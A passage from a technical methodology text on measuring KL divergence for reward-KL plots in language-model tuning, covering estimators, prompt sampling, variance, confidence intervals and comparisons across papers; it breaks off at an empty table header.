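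If only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens are available, k1 is the safer value to report. Per-token k3 can be computed from the same log-probabilities and can be less noisy when tuning has changed each next-token distribution only slightly. If the averages of k1 and k3 differ by more than sampling error, the tokens may have been sampled from a different distribution than the one used to score them. Close agreement makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a sample can miss the rare tokens that would make the averages differ. If the full distributions are available but too large to store, the top-k estimator with its extra draw is a good compromise.

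k3 on whole responses is unsuitable for most reward-KL plots. At 5 nats, a typical response has a ratio below 0.01, and the correction depends almost entirely on responses that the sample is unlikely to contain.

Reweighting is useful for estimating the maximum-reward curve as long as the curve stops well below log n. A cautious rule requires the equivalent of at least 100 responses per prompt. With 10,000 samples per prompt, this rule allows KL values up to 4.6 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take about 2.2 million samples per prompt.

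## Which prompts, how many, and how many samples of each

The reported KL is an average over a set of prompts, so it depends on which prompts are in the set. Suppose the average KL is 2 nats on ordinary prompts and 25 nats on the kind of prompt that the training targeted. A set with 20% targeted prompts gives a KL of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.6 nats, and a set with 50% gives 13.5 nats.

Collecting more data does not remove the difference between the two values. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink as an experimenter adds items and repeated runs from the effects of fixed choices such as temperature, which stay the same at any sample size. The source of the prompts is a fixed choice in this sense, so using ten thousand prompts from the first set would only make the estimate of 6.6 more precise.

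A paper can avoid much of this problem by reporting the KL for each kind of prompt, because a reader who knows the values 2 and 25 can calculate the average for any mixture.

### Choosing the prompts

The easiest KL value to get is the one the training program logs, which is measured on training prompts. Tuning acts directly on those prompts, so the policy may have moved further from the reference on them than on new prompts from the same source, especially if training repeated them many times. Held-out prompts avoid this problem. For example, the main experiment in *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) used one corpus both to set the training mixture and to measure an approximate KL from a target model, so the experimenters repeated the measurement on two held-out corpora. Their method still beat the baseline in every setting.

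A reward-KL plot should use held-out prompts from the task that the reward measures, with the same prompts for both axes. A reward averaged over summarization prompts and a KL averaged over general chat prompts describe the model's behavior on different tasks. KL on general prompts is still worth measuring to support a claim that tuning didn't change the model's behavior on other tasks, but it belongs in a separate column or plot.

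Prompt length affects the KL because a longer prompt determines more of the continuation. In the simplified film-review case from the previous section, the KL was 0.05 nats after a positive opening and 2.29 after a negative one. If the corpus contains equal numbers of both, the KL averages 1.17 nats over openings long enough to reveal the sentiment. After openings too short to reveal it, the reference model writes a negative review 47.5% of the time, halfway between its rates for the two kinds of opening, and the KL is 0.64 nats. A longer prompt can also lower the KL, since the two models' output distributions become more similar when the prompt leaves only one sensible answer.

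The last choice is how to weight the prompts, which matters most for per-token KL. Suppose half the prompts are ordinary, with 2 nats over 400 tokens, and half are targeted, with 25 nats over 100 tokens. Averaging the prompts' per-token values gives 0.13 nats, while dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.054, because only a fifth of the tokens come from targeted prompts. Weighting prompts equally is the better default. If some prompts have more responses than others, the experimenter should average within each prompt first and then across prompts.

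### Whether KL on one task predicts change elsewhere

Research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities during tuning, has tested how well KL measured on one set of prompts predicts behavior on others. Most of this research uses KL(ρ ‖ π), which is measured on responses from the reference model, so the values are not directly comparable with those on a reward-KL plot.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested its accuracy on unrelated benchmarks to measure forgetting. They measured KL only on prompts from the new task, because the set of earlier tasks is too large to cover. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, KL(π ‖ ρ) explained 93%. These results suggest that KL on the new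 task's prompts can serve as a proxy for broader change in the model, at least when the task and starting model are held fixed.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker correlation, 0.52, between KL and forgetting. They estimated KL from 100 evaluation examples for models tuned on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). Differences between these prompt sets probably explain much of the weakness. One Llama model tuned on MMLU had a KL of 39 and lost 34.6 percentage points on other tasks, while the same model tuned on Countdown in the same way had a KL of 797 and lost 25.3. The 18 pairs of values in the table for their two smaller models reproduce the overall correlation of 0.52, but within a single task the correlation is 0.90 for MMLU, 0.90 for Countdown and 0.75 for IFEval. Each of these rests on only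 six models, but they fit the idea that KL ranks models reasonably well on one set of prompts, while values from different sets are not comparable.

Even on a single task, the relation between KL and forgetting is not reliable. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured per-token KL on the training data. KL rose with forgetting on the KUP dataset, but on BioASQ, models with higher KL often forgot less. Each comparison also had six models.

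Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the KL has to be computed on prompts from the old tasks. They tuned vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, and a KL penalty on current-task prompts did not consistently improve final accuracy. They also prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most the reward's range times √(KL/2), where the sequence-level KL is measured on that task's prompts. For a reward between 0 and 1, this bound reaches the largest possible loss at 2 nats, so it is little use for most models on a reward-KL plot. No similar bound holds for KL on other prompts, because a model can change completely on one set of prompts while staying the same on another.

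Luo and colleagues measured the same model on prompts from several earlier tasks, but they report only the average over tasks. Chen and colleagues measured a different tuned model for each task. Neither paper therefore shows how much one model's KL varies between prompt sets. Most papers could report separate values for two or three sets with little extra work.

### Two sources of variance

After choosing the source of the prompts, the experimenter must choose the number of prompts, P, and the number of responses to each, M.

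Let Kᵢ be the true KL for prompt i. The average log-ratio of M responses to that prompt is Kᵢ plus a sampling error. Two variances matter:

- the between-prompt variance, σ_b², which is the variance of Kᵢ across prompts;
- the within-prompt variance, σ_w², which is the variance of the log-ratio among responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts.

The sampling error has a mean of zero for every prompt, so it is uncorrelated with Kᵢ, and the two variances add. One prompt's average therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/M. Averaging over P independently chosen prompts divides this by P:

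variance of the mean = σ_b²/P + σ_w²/(PM).

Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the second term. Extra prompts reduce both.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of accuracy scores in the same way. In comparisons between pairs of models, the within-question part was usually larger than the between-question part at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. On one coding benchmark, the between-question part was larger at a temperature of 0.2, though the total variance was about the same as at 0.8. Wang cautions that all the data come from tests of correctness, so the proportions may differ for log-ratios.

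### A worked example

The film-review experiment from the previous section gives a realistic σ_w of 3.6 nats, if the ± 0.16 for k1 with one response per prompt is the spread of the average over all 512 prompts.

Amini and colleagues do not say this outright, but they describe their results as aggregated over prompts, and a spread of 0.16 nats is plausible for an aggregate. It would be remarkably small for single responses at their KL of 6.76 nats. When the three-token example from earlier sections is extended to reach that KL, its standard deviation is 3.5 nats per response.

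Every repetition used the same 512 prompts, so the ± 0.16 doesn't include between-prompt variance. It describes how much the estimate would change with new responses, but understates how much it would change with new prompts. The paper doesn't report σ_b, so the table assumes 3 nats. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two parts.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Standard error, nats |
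|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| 512 | 4,000 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0.13 |

The first four rows use 512 responses each, but the standard error nearly quadruples from the first to the fourth. The last row matches the full experiment's size, about 2 million responses. As an estimate for film reviews in general, its average would be no more precise than one from about 1,260 prompts with one response each.

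These results depend on the assumption that σ_b is 3 nats. If it were 1 nat, the standard errors for 512 × 1 and 64 × 8 would be 0.17 and 0.20, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

A common mistake is to treat all PM responses as independent. The standard deviation of a single response to a random prompt is √(3² + 3.6²) = 4.7 nats, and dividing by √512 gives a standard error of 0.21 nats for each of the first four rows. For 64 prompts with eight responses each, that is about half the true standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related observations. Prompts can also be related, for instance when several are excerpts from the same book, and the number of books then matters more than the number of excerpts.

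A better estimator also reduces only the within-prompt part. In the same experiment, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator lowers σ_w from 3.6 to about 2.5 nats. This cuts the standard error from 0.21 to 0.17 with 512 prompts and one response each, but only from 0.41 to 0.39 with 64 prompts and eight responses each. Lowering the temperature might reduce σ_w too, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against adjusting temperature to reduce variance. For KL, a new temperature also changes the quantity being estimated.

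When the prompts fall into known groups, the experimenter can reduce the between-prompt part without drawing more samples. In the opening example, with 20% targeted prompts, the gap between 2 and 25 nats alone gives a σ_b of 9.2 nats. If the experimenter draws 512 prompts at random, the share of targeted prompts varies by chance, which alone produces a standard error of 0.41 nats. Drawing 102 targeted and 410 ordinary prompts, and weighting the two group averages by 0.2 and 0.8, removes this source of error.

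### The best number of responses per prompt

If a new prompt costs nothing beyond its responses, one response per prompt gives the lowest variance for a given budget. The answer changes when prompts are expensive. Let c_p be the cost of adding a prompt and c_s the cost of generating and scoring one response, so the total cost is P(c_p + M·c_s). For a fixed budget, the variance of the mean is then proportional to

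(σ_b² + σ_w²/M) · (c_p + M·c_s).

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on M. One is σ_b²·c_s·M, which grows with M, and the other is σ_w²·c_p/M, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

M = (σ_w/σ_b) · √(c_p/c_s).

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing a budget between cheap automatic scores and expensive reference labels.

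In the worked example, σ_w/σ_b is 1.2, so the best M is 1 if a prompt costs as much as a response, 4 if it costs 10 times as much, and 12 if it costs 100 times as much. Prompts from a public dataset cost almost nothing, so M = 1 is usually right for them. A prompt is expensive if an expert has to write it, or if it contains a long document that both models must process before the response begins.

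Small departures from the best M raise the standard error only slightly. Suppose each prompt uses as much of the budget as 10 responses, and the whole budget would cover 2,000 responses. That budget allows 142 prompts with four responses each, for a standard error of 0.29 nats; 111 prompts with eight each, for 0.31; or 181 prompts with one each, for 0.35.

### When to draw many responses per prompt

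Sampling many responses per prompt makes sense when the prompt set is itself the target. A company might want the KL on 64 specific prompts its product uses, or a research group might want to reproduce a value on a published list. The first term of the variance then disappears, because the estimate doesn't have to generalize to other prompts. In the worked example, eight responses to each of 64 prompts give a standard error of 0.16 nats for those prompts, compared with 0.41 for the population they came from. Wang thinks a fixed target like this is rare in accuracy tests, where the questions usually stand for a broader ability. It is also rare in reward-KL plots, most of which support claims about a training method.

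With a fixed set of prompts, drawing more responses to those whose log-ratios vary most also makes the estimate more precise. *Position* (2025) proposes a pilot run on every question, followed by Neyman allocation, which divides the remaining samples among the questions in proportion to their standard deviations. If half the prompts have a standard deviation of 1 nat and half have 6 nats, this rule lowers the variance of the mean by about a third compared with drawing the same number of responses to each prompt.

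Two recent methods for accuracy tests also divide the sampling unequally. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreement between the repeats to bound the error. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the median confidence interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling. The method in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise enough. In an example with 200 items and 10 runs, this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions.

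Stopping early is riskier for KL, since a prompt's estimate can look precise only because its rare, extreme responses haven't appeared yet. Pilditch guards against a similar problem by sampling more cautiously when an item's success rate is close to zero. An adaptive KL measurement would need a comparable rule, such as a minimum number of responses for every prompt.

Estimating the KL for individual prompts also requires many responses. With σ_w = 3.6 nats, a standard error of 0.5 nats for a single prompt takes about 52 responses. If each prompt had only one response, a histogram of the estimates would have a standard deviation of 4.7 nats, even though the true KL values have a standard deviation of only 3 nats, and the prompts at its upper end would be there partly by chance. Anyone looking for the prompts on which tuning changed the model most should draw new responses to the prompts with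 the highest estimates before reporting them.

Heavy-tailed log-ratios are a further reason to sample more responses per prompt. Suppose 99% of responses have a log-ratio of 5 nats and 1% fall into long repetitive loops with a log-ratio of 100. The within-prompt standard deviation is then 9.5 nats, and if adding a prompt takes the same resources as sampling 10 responses, the best number of responses per prompt, M, rises from 4 to 10. If prompts are easy to add, sampling from new ones is just as good a way to catch the rare responses, unless only certain prompts produce them, in which case the extra responses should go to those prompts.

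The reweighting estimate from the previous section needs many responses to each prompt, because it cannot exceed log n with n responses per prompt, and averaging over more prompts does not raise that limit.

### Estimating both variances from a pilot run

A pilot run with at least two responses per prompt provides everything the formulas need.

1. For each prompt, compute the sample variance of its log-ratios, dividing by M − 1. The average over prompts estimates σ_w².

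2. Compute each prompt's mean log-ratio, and then the sample variance of these means, dividing by P − 1.

3. Subtract the estimate of σ_w² divided by M from the result of step 2. What remains estimates σ_b².

We subtract this term because sampling error makes the prompt means more spread out than the true KL values. For example, suppose two samples from each of three prompts give log-ratios of 4 and 8, 1 and 3, and 10 and 16. The sample variances are 8, 2 and 18, so the estimate of σ_w² is their average, 9.3. The means are 6, 2 and 13, with a variance of 31. Subtracting 9.3/2 leaves 26.3 for σ_b². The estimated standard deviations are therefore 3.1 nats within prompts and 5.1 between them. With so few prompts these estimates would be very rough, and the subtraction can even give a negative number, which means the pilot was too small to distinguish σ_b from zero.

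Wang shows that estimating the within-prompt variance from the individual prompts is much more precise than running the whole measurement a few times and taking the variance of the results, which discards most of the information. In a simulation with 100 prompts and five answers to each, the second estimate had about 500 times the variance of the first. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, the factor would equal the number of prompts.

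For a pilot, 50 to 100 prompts with two to four responses each is reasonable. If the prompt means are roughly normal, 50 prompts are enough to estimate the variance of those means to within about 20%, which is accurate enough to choose M. Heavy tails make the pilot less reliable. In the example with repetitive loops, a pilot of 50 prompts with two responses each would contain no loops 37% of the time, and its estimate of the within-prompt variance would then be zero. Plotting the individual log-ratios and checking for responses that reached the maximum length help to catch such cases.

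The pilot also determines how large the main run should be. For a target standard error s, the number of prompts is

P = (σ_b² + σ_w²/M) / s².

With the values from the worked example and one response per prompt, a standard error of 0.3 nats requires about 250 prompts, and 0.1 nats requires about 2,200. A few hundred prompts are therefore too few to measure each method's KL precisely enough when two methods differ by only 0.2 nats. Using the same prompts for both can make the estimate of their difference more precise than the estimate of either KL.

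## Confidence intervals for points and curves

Each standard error in the previous section describes a single number, but a frontier point consists of two numbers, usually measured on the same responses. A comparison of training methods uses many such points.

### What an interval has to cover

How wide a confidence interval should be depends on the claim it supports. The film-review example had 64 prompts, eight responses to each, and standard deviations of 3.6 nats within prompts and 3 nats between them. Suppose also that the model's true KL varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 1 nat.

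| Claim about | What would differ in a repeat | Standard error, nats |
|---|---|---|
| This model on these 64 prompts | responses | 0.16 |
| This model on prompts of this kind | responses, prompts | 0.41 |
| This training method on prompts of this kind | responses, prompts, training run | 1.08 |

An interval over responses alone therefore shows only how much the KL estimate would change if the same model responded to the same prompts again. Most papers that plot reward against KL make claims of the third kind, for which extra prompts soon stop helping. Even 10,000 prompts would leave a standard error of 1 nat, whereas five training runs on the original 64 prompts would lower it to about 0.59. The 1 nat of variation between runs is an assumption, but Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds could end at quite different KL values.

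Published intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. One cause is treating related items as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating questions about the same passage as a cluster raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on the DROP reading benchmark, but by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. The size of the correction depends on how similar the scores within a cluster are.

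A curve can be smooth and still have a large error. Wang points out that a training curve uses the same questions at every checkpoint, so its jitter doesn't include the error from the choice of questions. The same is true of a reward-KL curve. If tuning happened to change the model unusually little on the chosen prompts, every point on the curve shifts left.

### Resampling whole prompts

The prompt-level bootstrap covers responses and prompts at once. It needs the log-ratio and the reward of every response, grouped by prompt.

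1. From the P prompts, draw P at random with replacement. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Take each drawn prompt with all its responses.
3. Recompute the mean reward and the mean KL from this one draw. If the vertical axis shows a gain over the untuned model, recompute the untuned model's reward on the same drawn prompts.
4. Repeat several thousand times and keep every pair of values.

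The resulting cloud of points shows how far the frontier point could move with other prompts and responses. The experimenter doesn't need to resample the responses within each prompt, because the prompt averages already contain the response noise and resampling again would count much of it twice. Drawing individual responses from one large pool would repeat the mistake of treating them all as independent. If several prompts come from the same book or conversation, the experimenter should resample whole books or conversations.

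*Adding Error Bars to Evals* says the bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain average over prompts, since a formula gives the same standard error. For a frontier point, the formula uses the variances and covariance of the prompt-level rewards and KL values, all divided by the number of prompts, P. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that aren't plain averages, such as per-token KL with a random total length, or the gap between two interpolated curves. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons with repeated responses to each item, though its methods are decades old and easy to program.

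Neither method is reliable with few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often different intervals contained them. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with smaller samples, and bootstrap intervals also covered the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. When the questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage at every sample size.

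Bowyer and colleagues simulated right-or-wrong scores and other categorical outcomes, so their figures don't carry over directly to KL, and their Bayesian models don't fit log-ratios. Reliable intervals may well be harder to get for KL, because log-ratios can have long tails and a bootstrap only redraws responses already in the sample. Suppose again that 1% of responses are repetitive loops with a log-ratio of 100 and the rest have a log-ratio of 5. With 200 prompts and one response each, 13% of samples contain no loop. For those samples, the bootstrap interval has zero width at 5 nats, while the true KL is 5.95.

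The sample size for these intervals is the number of prompts, so 16 prompts with 32 responses each give a sample size of 16. With so few prompts, a 95% interval that uses the normal multiplier of 1.96 is too narrow. Using the t distribution's multiplier of 2.13 partly corrects this, but using a few hundred prompts is a better solution.

### A region instead of two bars

Most plots that show uncertainty draw a horizontal bar for KL and a vertical bar for reward. Two 95% bars define a rectangle, which contains the true point only about 90% of the time if the errors are independent. The rectangle also doesn't show the correlation between the errors.

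Suppose the standard errors are 0.2 nats for KL and 0.03 for reward, with a correlation of 0.5. Consider two candidates for the true point. One lies 1.5 standard errors to the right of the measured point and 1.5 above it. The other lies 1.5 to the right and 1.5 below. Both are inside the rectangle. For errors x and y in units of their standard errors, with correlation c, the 95% region is the ellipse

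(x² − 2cxy + y²) / (1 − c²) ≤ 5.99.

The upper candidate gives 3.0, which is below the limit of 5.99 and so inside the ellipse, while the lower one gives 9.0 and is well outside. The data are therefore compatible with a policy that has more KL and more reward than measured, but hardly with one that has more KL and less reward, which is the case that would weaken a claim of superiority. With only 16 prompts, the limit rises to about 8.0.

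A positive correlation is likely on the rising part of a frontier, because tuning makes high-reward responses more probable and so gives them high log-ratios. The policy with the highest reward at its KL is the extreme case. Its probabilities are proportional to the reference model's times exp(reward/β), so for each prompt

log-ratio = reward/β − constant.

If a sample happens to contain too many high-reward responses, the mean reward and the k1 estimate of KL are both too high, and the reward error is β times the KL error. The slope of the maximum-reward curve at this policy is also β, so response noise moves the measured point along the curve's tangent and hardly changes its height relative to the curve.

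The Rao-Blackwellized estimator usually gives a more precise KL, but it can give a less precise height, because it removes some of the error that would have cancelled against the error in the reward. In the three-token example, if the reward is 0.15 times the log-ratio, k1 leaves no error in height, while the Rao-Blackwellized estimator leaves a standard deviation of 0.059 per response. Trained policies are usually some way from the optimum, so the cancellation will be partial. An experimenter who cares more about height than KL can compute the height with both estimators and keep the less variable one, preferably choosing between them on a pilot run.

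### How KL error becomes reward error

A point's height above or below a curve is its reward minus the curve's reward at the same KL. An error in KL changes the place where the comparison happens, and the slope of the curve converts it into reward. If s is the slope, σ_r and σ_k are the standard errors of reward and KL, and c is their correlation, then

variance of the height = σ_r² + s²σ_k² − 2·s·c·σ_r·σ_k.

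With a slope of 0.15 reward units per nat, a KL error of 0.2 nats corresponds to 0.03 reward units. If the reward error is also 0.03, the error in a point's height above the curve is 0.042 when the two errors are independent, 0.03 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.052 when it is −0.5.

Vertical error bars alone omit the uncertainty in KL. This matters little where the curve is flat, but at low KL, where the curve is steepest, the horizontal error can be larger than the vertical error. Past the peak of an overoptimized reward, the slope is negative, so a positive correlation between the two errors makes the curve's height less certain. A slope of −0.15 and a correlation of 0.5 again give an error of 0.052.

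The formula treats the comparison curve as known. If the curve comes from another set of trained models, it has its own errors, so the same bootstrap should include both sides of the comparison.

### Comparing two methods at the same KL

Two methods should run on the same prompts, so that the comparison can use the difference on each prompt. Some prompts produce a high KL or a high reward under almost any tuning, and this shared part cancels. If two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. (*Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through this case and reports a reduction of a third, but its formula gives a half.)

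Pairing also changes the best number of responses to draw per prompt. In the film-review example, suppose both methods have the variances given earlier and their true KL values have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. The between-prompt standard deviation of the difference is only 1.9 nats, while the within-prompt standard deviation rises to 5.1 because both models contribute response noise. If adding a prompt takes the same resources as drawing 10 responses, the best number per prompt rises from about 4 to about 8. In one of Wang's accuracy comparisons between two training runs from the same checkpoint, the standard error due to the questions was only about a sixth of that due to the responses.

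The two models will rarely have the same KL. Suppose method A has a KL of 5.0 nats and a reward of 0.80, and method B has 5.4 nats and 0.84. At a slope of 0.15 reward per nat, the extra 0.4 nats predict a reward gain of 0.06. B gains only 0.04, so it is 0.02 behind A after adjusting for KL, even though its raw reward is higher. At a slope of 0.10, the two are equal. Because the result depends on the slope, it is better to train or select models that are close in KL before comparing them.

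The adjusted difference has a simple form at the level of the prompt. For each one, the experimenter computes reward minus s times KL under each method and subtracts one result from the other. The mean of these differences is the gap in height, and their standard deviation gives the error. By the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, detecting a gap δ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes

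P = 7.85 × (variance of the per-prompt difference) / δ².

If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 and the gap is 0.05, this comes to 785 prompts.

Averaging over neighboring checkpoints can reduce the amount of data needed. Wang compared two training curves on a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, where one run was ahead throughout. An unpaired bootstrap did not distinguish the runs. A paired bootstrap put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. On a reward-KL plot, the experimenter has to average both the rewards and the KL values. The averaged point lies slightly below a concave curve, so the two methods being compared need the same averaging window, covering a similar range of KL.

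#### Interpolating between checkpoints

When a curve has few checkpoints, interpolating between them can cause more error than sampling does. Suppose two methods have the same curve, with a reward gain of 0.3 times the square root of KL. One has a checkpoint at 4 nats, where the gain is 0.60. The other has checkpoints only at 1 and 9 nats, and a straight line between them gives 0.525 at 4 nats. The first method appears better by 0.075, nearly twice the error in height calculated above. If the second method had checkpoints at 3 and 5 nats instead, the line would be only 0.005 too low.

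Resampling prompts does not reveal this error, because every resample has the same gaps between checkpoints. The straight line between two checkpoints is still a fair account of what the two models can achieve together, because choosing between them at random for each response gives exactly the interpolated reward, with a KL no higher than the interpolated KL. The line becomes misleading when a paper presents it as the method's own frontier and compares it with a method whose checkpoints are more closely spaced.

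#### Bands around a whole curve

To draw a confidence band for the gap between the two methods' curves, the experimenter repeatedly draws a set of prompts, uses that set for every checkpoint of both methods, recomputes the curves, and records the gap at fixed KL values. The middle 95% of the gaps at each KL value form a pointwise band, which suits a claim about a single KL value chosen in advance.

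A claim that one method is better at every KL value needs a wider band than pointwise intervals provide. With ten KL values and independent errors, at least one 95% pointwise interval would miss the truth about 40% of the time. Errors along a curve are strongly correlated, so the real figure is lower, and the bootstrap can account for the correlation. Dividing the change in the gap at each KL value by its standard error and keeping the largest absolute value gives one maximum per resample. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for the band.

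### Picking the best of many noisy points

A frontier runs through the best points, which can be best partly by luck. If 18 models are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of them will look about 1.8 standard errors better than the average. With a standard error of 0.042 in reward, its measured reward would be 0.077 too high. Errors common to all the models, such as those from an unusual set of prompts, shift every point together, so the relevant standard error includes only the errors that differ between models.

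The effect can also favor the method with the larger sweep. The best of 18 runs is expected to be 1.82 standard deviations above the mean and the best of five 1.16, an advantage of about 0.7 standard deviations from sweep size alone.

Research on multi-objective optimization has studied the same problem. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, describes three errors: a noisy front can leave out a solution that belongs on it, include one that doesn't, or lead a user to pick the wrong solution from it. He also uses a small example to show that noisier measurements can score better on a standard metric. He added increasing noise to a fixed set of solutions, and as the noise range grew from 0.01 to 0.2, the front's score improved from 12.7 to 7.1 (lower is better). Over the same range, the true quality of the solutions that a user would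 have picked got worse, from 13.0 to 13.4.

*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) evaluated selected points from a noisy Pareto front 100 times each. The results formed elliptical clouds, and the points on the original front were lucky outliers from those clouds. At higher noise levels, the fronts looked reasonable compared with the best known noise-free front, but evaluating the same solutions again did not reproduce them.

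The experimenter can remove the selection bias by using one set of prompts to decide which models and checkpoints belong on the frontier, then measuring only those on new prompts and plotting the new values. Some points will probably turn out to be dominated, but they should stay on the plot. Sampling new responses to the old prompts would remove only part of the bias, because those prompts may also have happened to favor the selected models.

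Evaluating the selected model on new prompts doesn't correct for a lucky training run. The best of 18 seeds may really be a better model than the other 17, in which case the new measurement will confirm it. But that measurement is weak evidence of what the method will produce next time. To estimate that, the experimenter has to retrain the selected configuration with new seeds.

### A test on the front as a whole

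Amini and colleagues compared KL penalty gradients based on k1 and on the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. They trained 18 models with each, varying β between 0.01 and 0.1, and pooled the results to find the joint front, the points for which no other point had both higher reward and lower KL. Models trained with the Rao-Blackwellized gradient made up 76% of the points on the front and 95% of those below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant in a permutation test.

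A permutation test for this question shuffles the two labels among the models many times, recomputes the share each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed share. The test suits a front well because selection makes the joint front too high in every shuffle as well as in the original data, so it favors neither label as long as the measurements were equally noisy. The test also reflects differences between training runs, which an interval around a single model cannot do.

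The permutation test's validity depends on which labels are shuffled, and the percentages suggest that the front contains several checkpoints from each run. If each model contributed one point, a share of 95% would require 18 of 19 points, so all 18 Rao-Blackwellized models would be on the front. Their share of the whole front could then be 78% (18 of 23) or 75% (18 of 24), but not 76%. If the points are checkpoints, the test has to shuffle the labels of whole runs. Shuffling the labels of single checkpoints would treat similar points from one run as independent evidence and make the result look more significant than it is.

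Even with a sound test, the share of points a method contributes to the front doesn't measure how large its advantage is. A method could supply 76% of the points while leading by a negligible amount of reward. The result supports the claim that the Rao-Blackwellized gradient tends to give better trade-offs for this task and model, and the difference in reward at a few KL values would show how much better they are.

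Amini and colleagues also trained five times with each gradient and plotted the mean and standard deviation of reward and KL at every step. The k1 runs varied widely on both, while the Rao-Blackwellized runs all reached high reward at a moderate KL. The team evaluated both sets with the same KL estimator and saw the same trend with the other estimator, so the choice of estimator for evaluation doesn't explain the difference. A single run is therefore a poor guide to the method, at least for the k1 gradient.

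Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and one method's estimate has to be about three times the other's before the difference is significant. A band of one standard deviation is narrower than a 95% interval for the mean of five runs, which extends 1.24 standard deviations each way. Separate bands for reward and KL don't show whether the runs ended at different places on one curve or on different curves. Computing each run's height relative to a common curve would distinguish these cases.

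### The best run of a sweep

For each method and task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted only the best run with a smooth learning curve, chosen from sweeps of 13 runs for safety and 15 for summarization. This rule excluded the two PPO summarization runs with the highest gains.

The excluded runs have noisier curves, which tends to inflate their reported gains because each gain is the maximum over a run. But judging smoothness after seeing the results leaves room for choice, and measuring the best checkpoints again on new prompts would have corrected for the noise without excluding any runs. The exclusion makes little difference here, as PPO reaches 48% of the limit's largest gain with the plotted run and 55% with the best excluded run.

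The paper concludes that PPO and GRPO both fall well short of the limit. Choosing the best run from a sweep understates this shortfall, because it makes both methods look better than they typically are. Five GRPO runs in the summarization sweep have identical listed settings and give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Their gains are 0.249, 0.251, 0.253, 0.256 and 0.277, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Picking the best of 15 runs with that spread would add about 0.02 to the gain, whereas the best GRPO run is 0.105 below the limit.

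The ranking of PPO and GRPO on the safety task is much less certain. GRPO's best run is only 0.033 ahead of PPO's. Two GRPO runs in the same sweep have identical listed settings but gained 2.104 and 1.909. Unless an unlisted setting explains that gap, repeating a run can change the result by about six times the difference between the methods.

The paper plots 95% bootstrap bands around its estimates of the theoretical limit as the number of samples per prompt changes. The bands show how precise each estimate is, but they don't correct its bias. Where a small sample makes the estimated curve too low, the band is too low as well. The trained runs have no comparable intervals. Running the best PPO and GRPO settings with several new seeds, and measuring the results on prompts that weren't used to choose those settings, would show whether either method is ahead on safety.

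## Comparing KL values between papers

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports a KL of 9.83 for a model tuned on dialogue. Amini and colleagues measured 6.76 nats for their film-review model. These values don't show which model moved further from its reference, because the tasks, prompts and reference models differ, and the decoding settings may differ too. Readers need to find out what each paper measured before comparing the values.

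### What five papers report

Wu and colleagues introduced P3O, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. They compared it with PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EXO, which trains a policy to match the best possible policy's probabilities on a set of sampled responses. The table compares both papers' setups with three from earlier sections. The entries for Amini and colleagues describe their estimator experiment. "Not stated" means the paper doesn't give the detail for its plot, while a dash means only that the table omits it.

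| | Gao and colleagues (2022) | Wu and colleagues (2023) | Ji and colleagues (2024) | Amini and colleagues (2025) | Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
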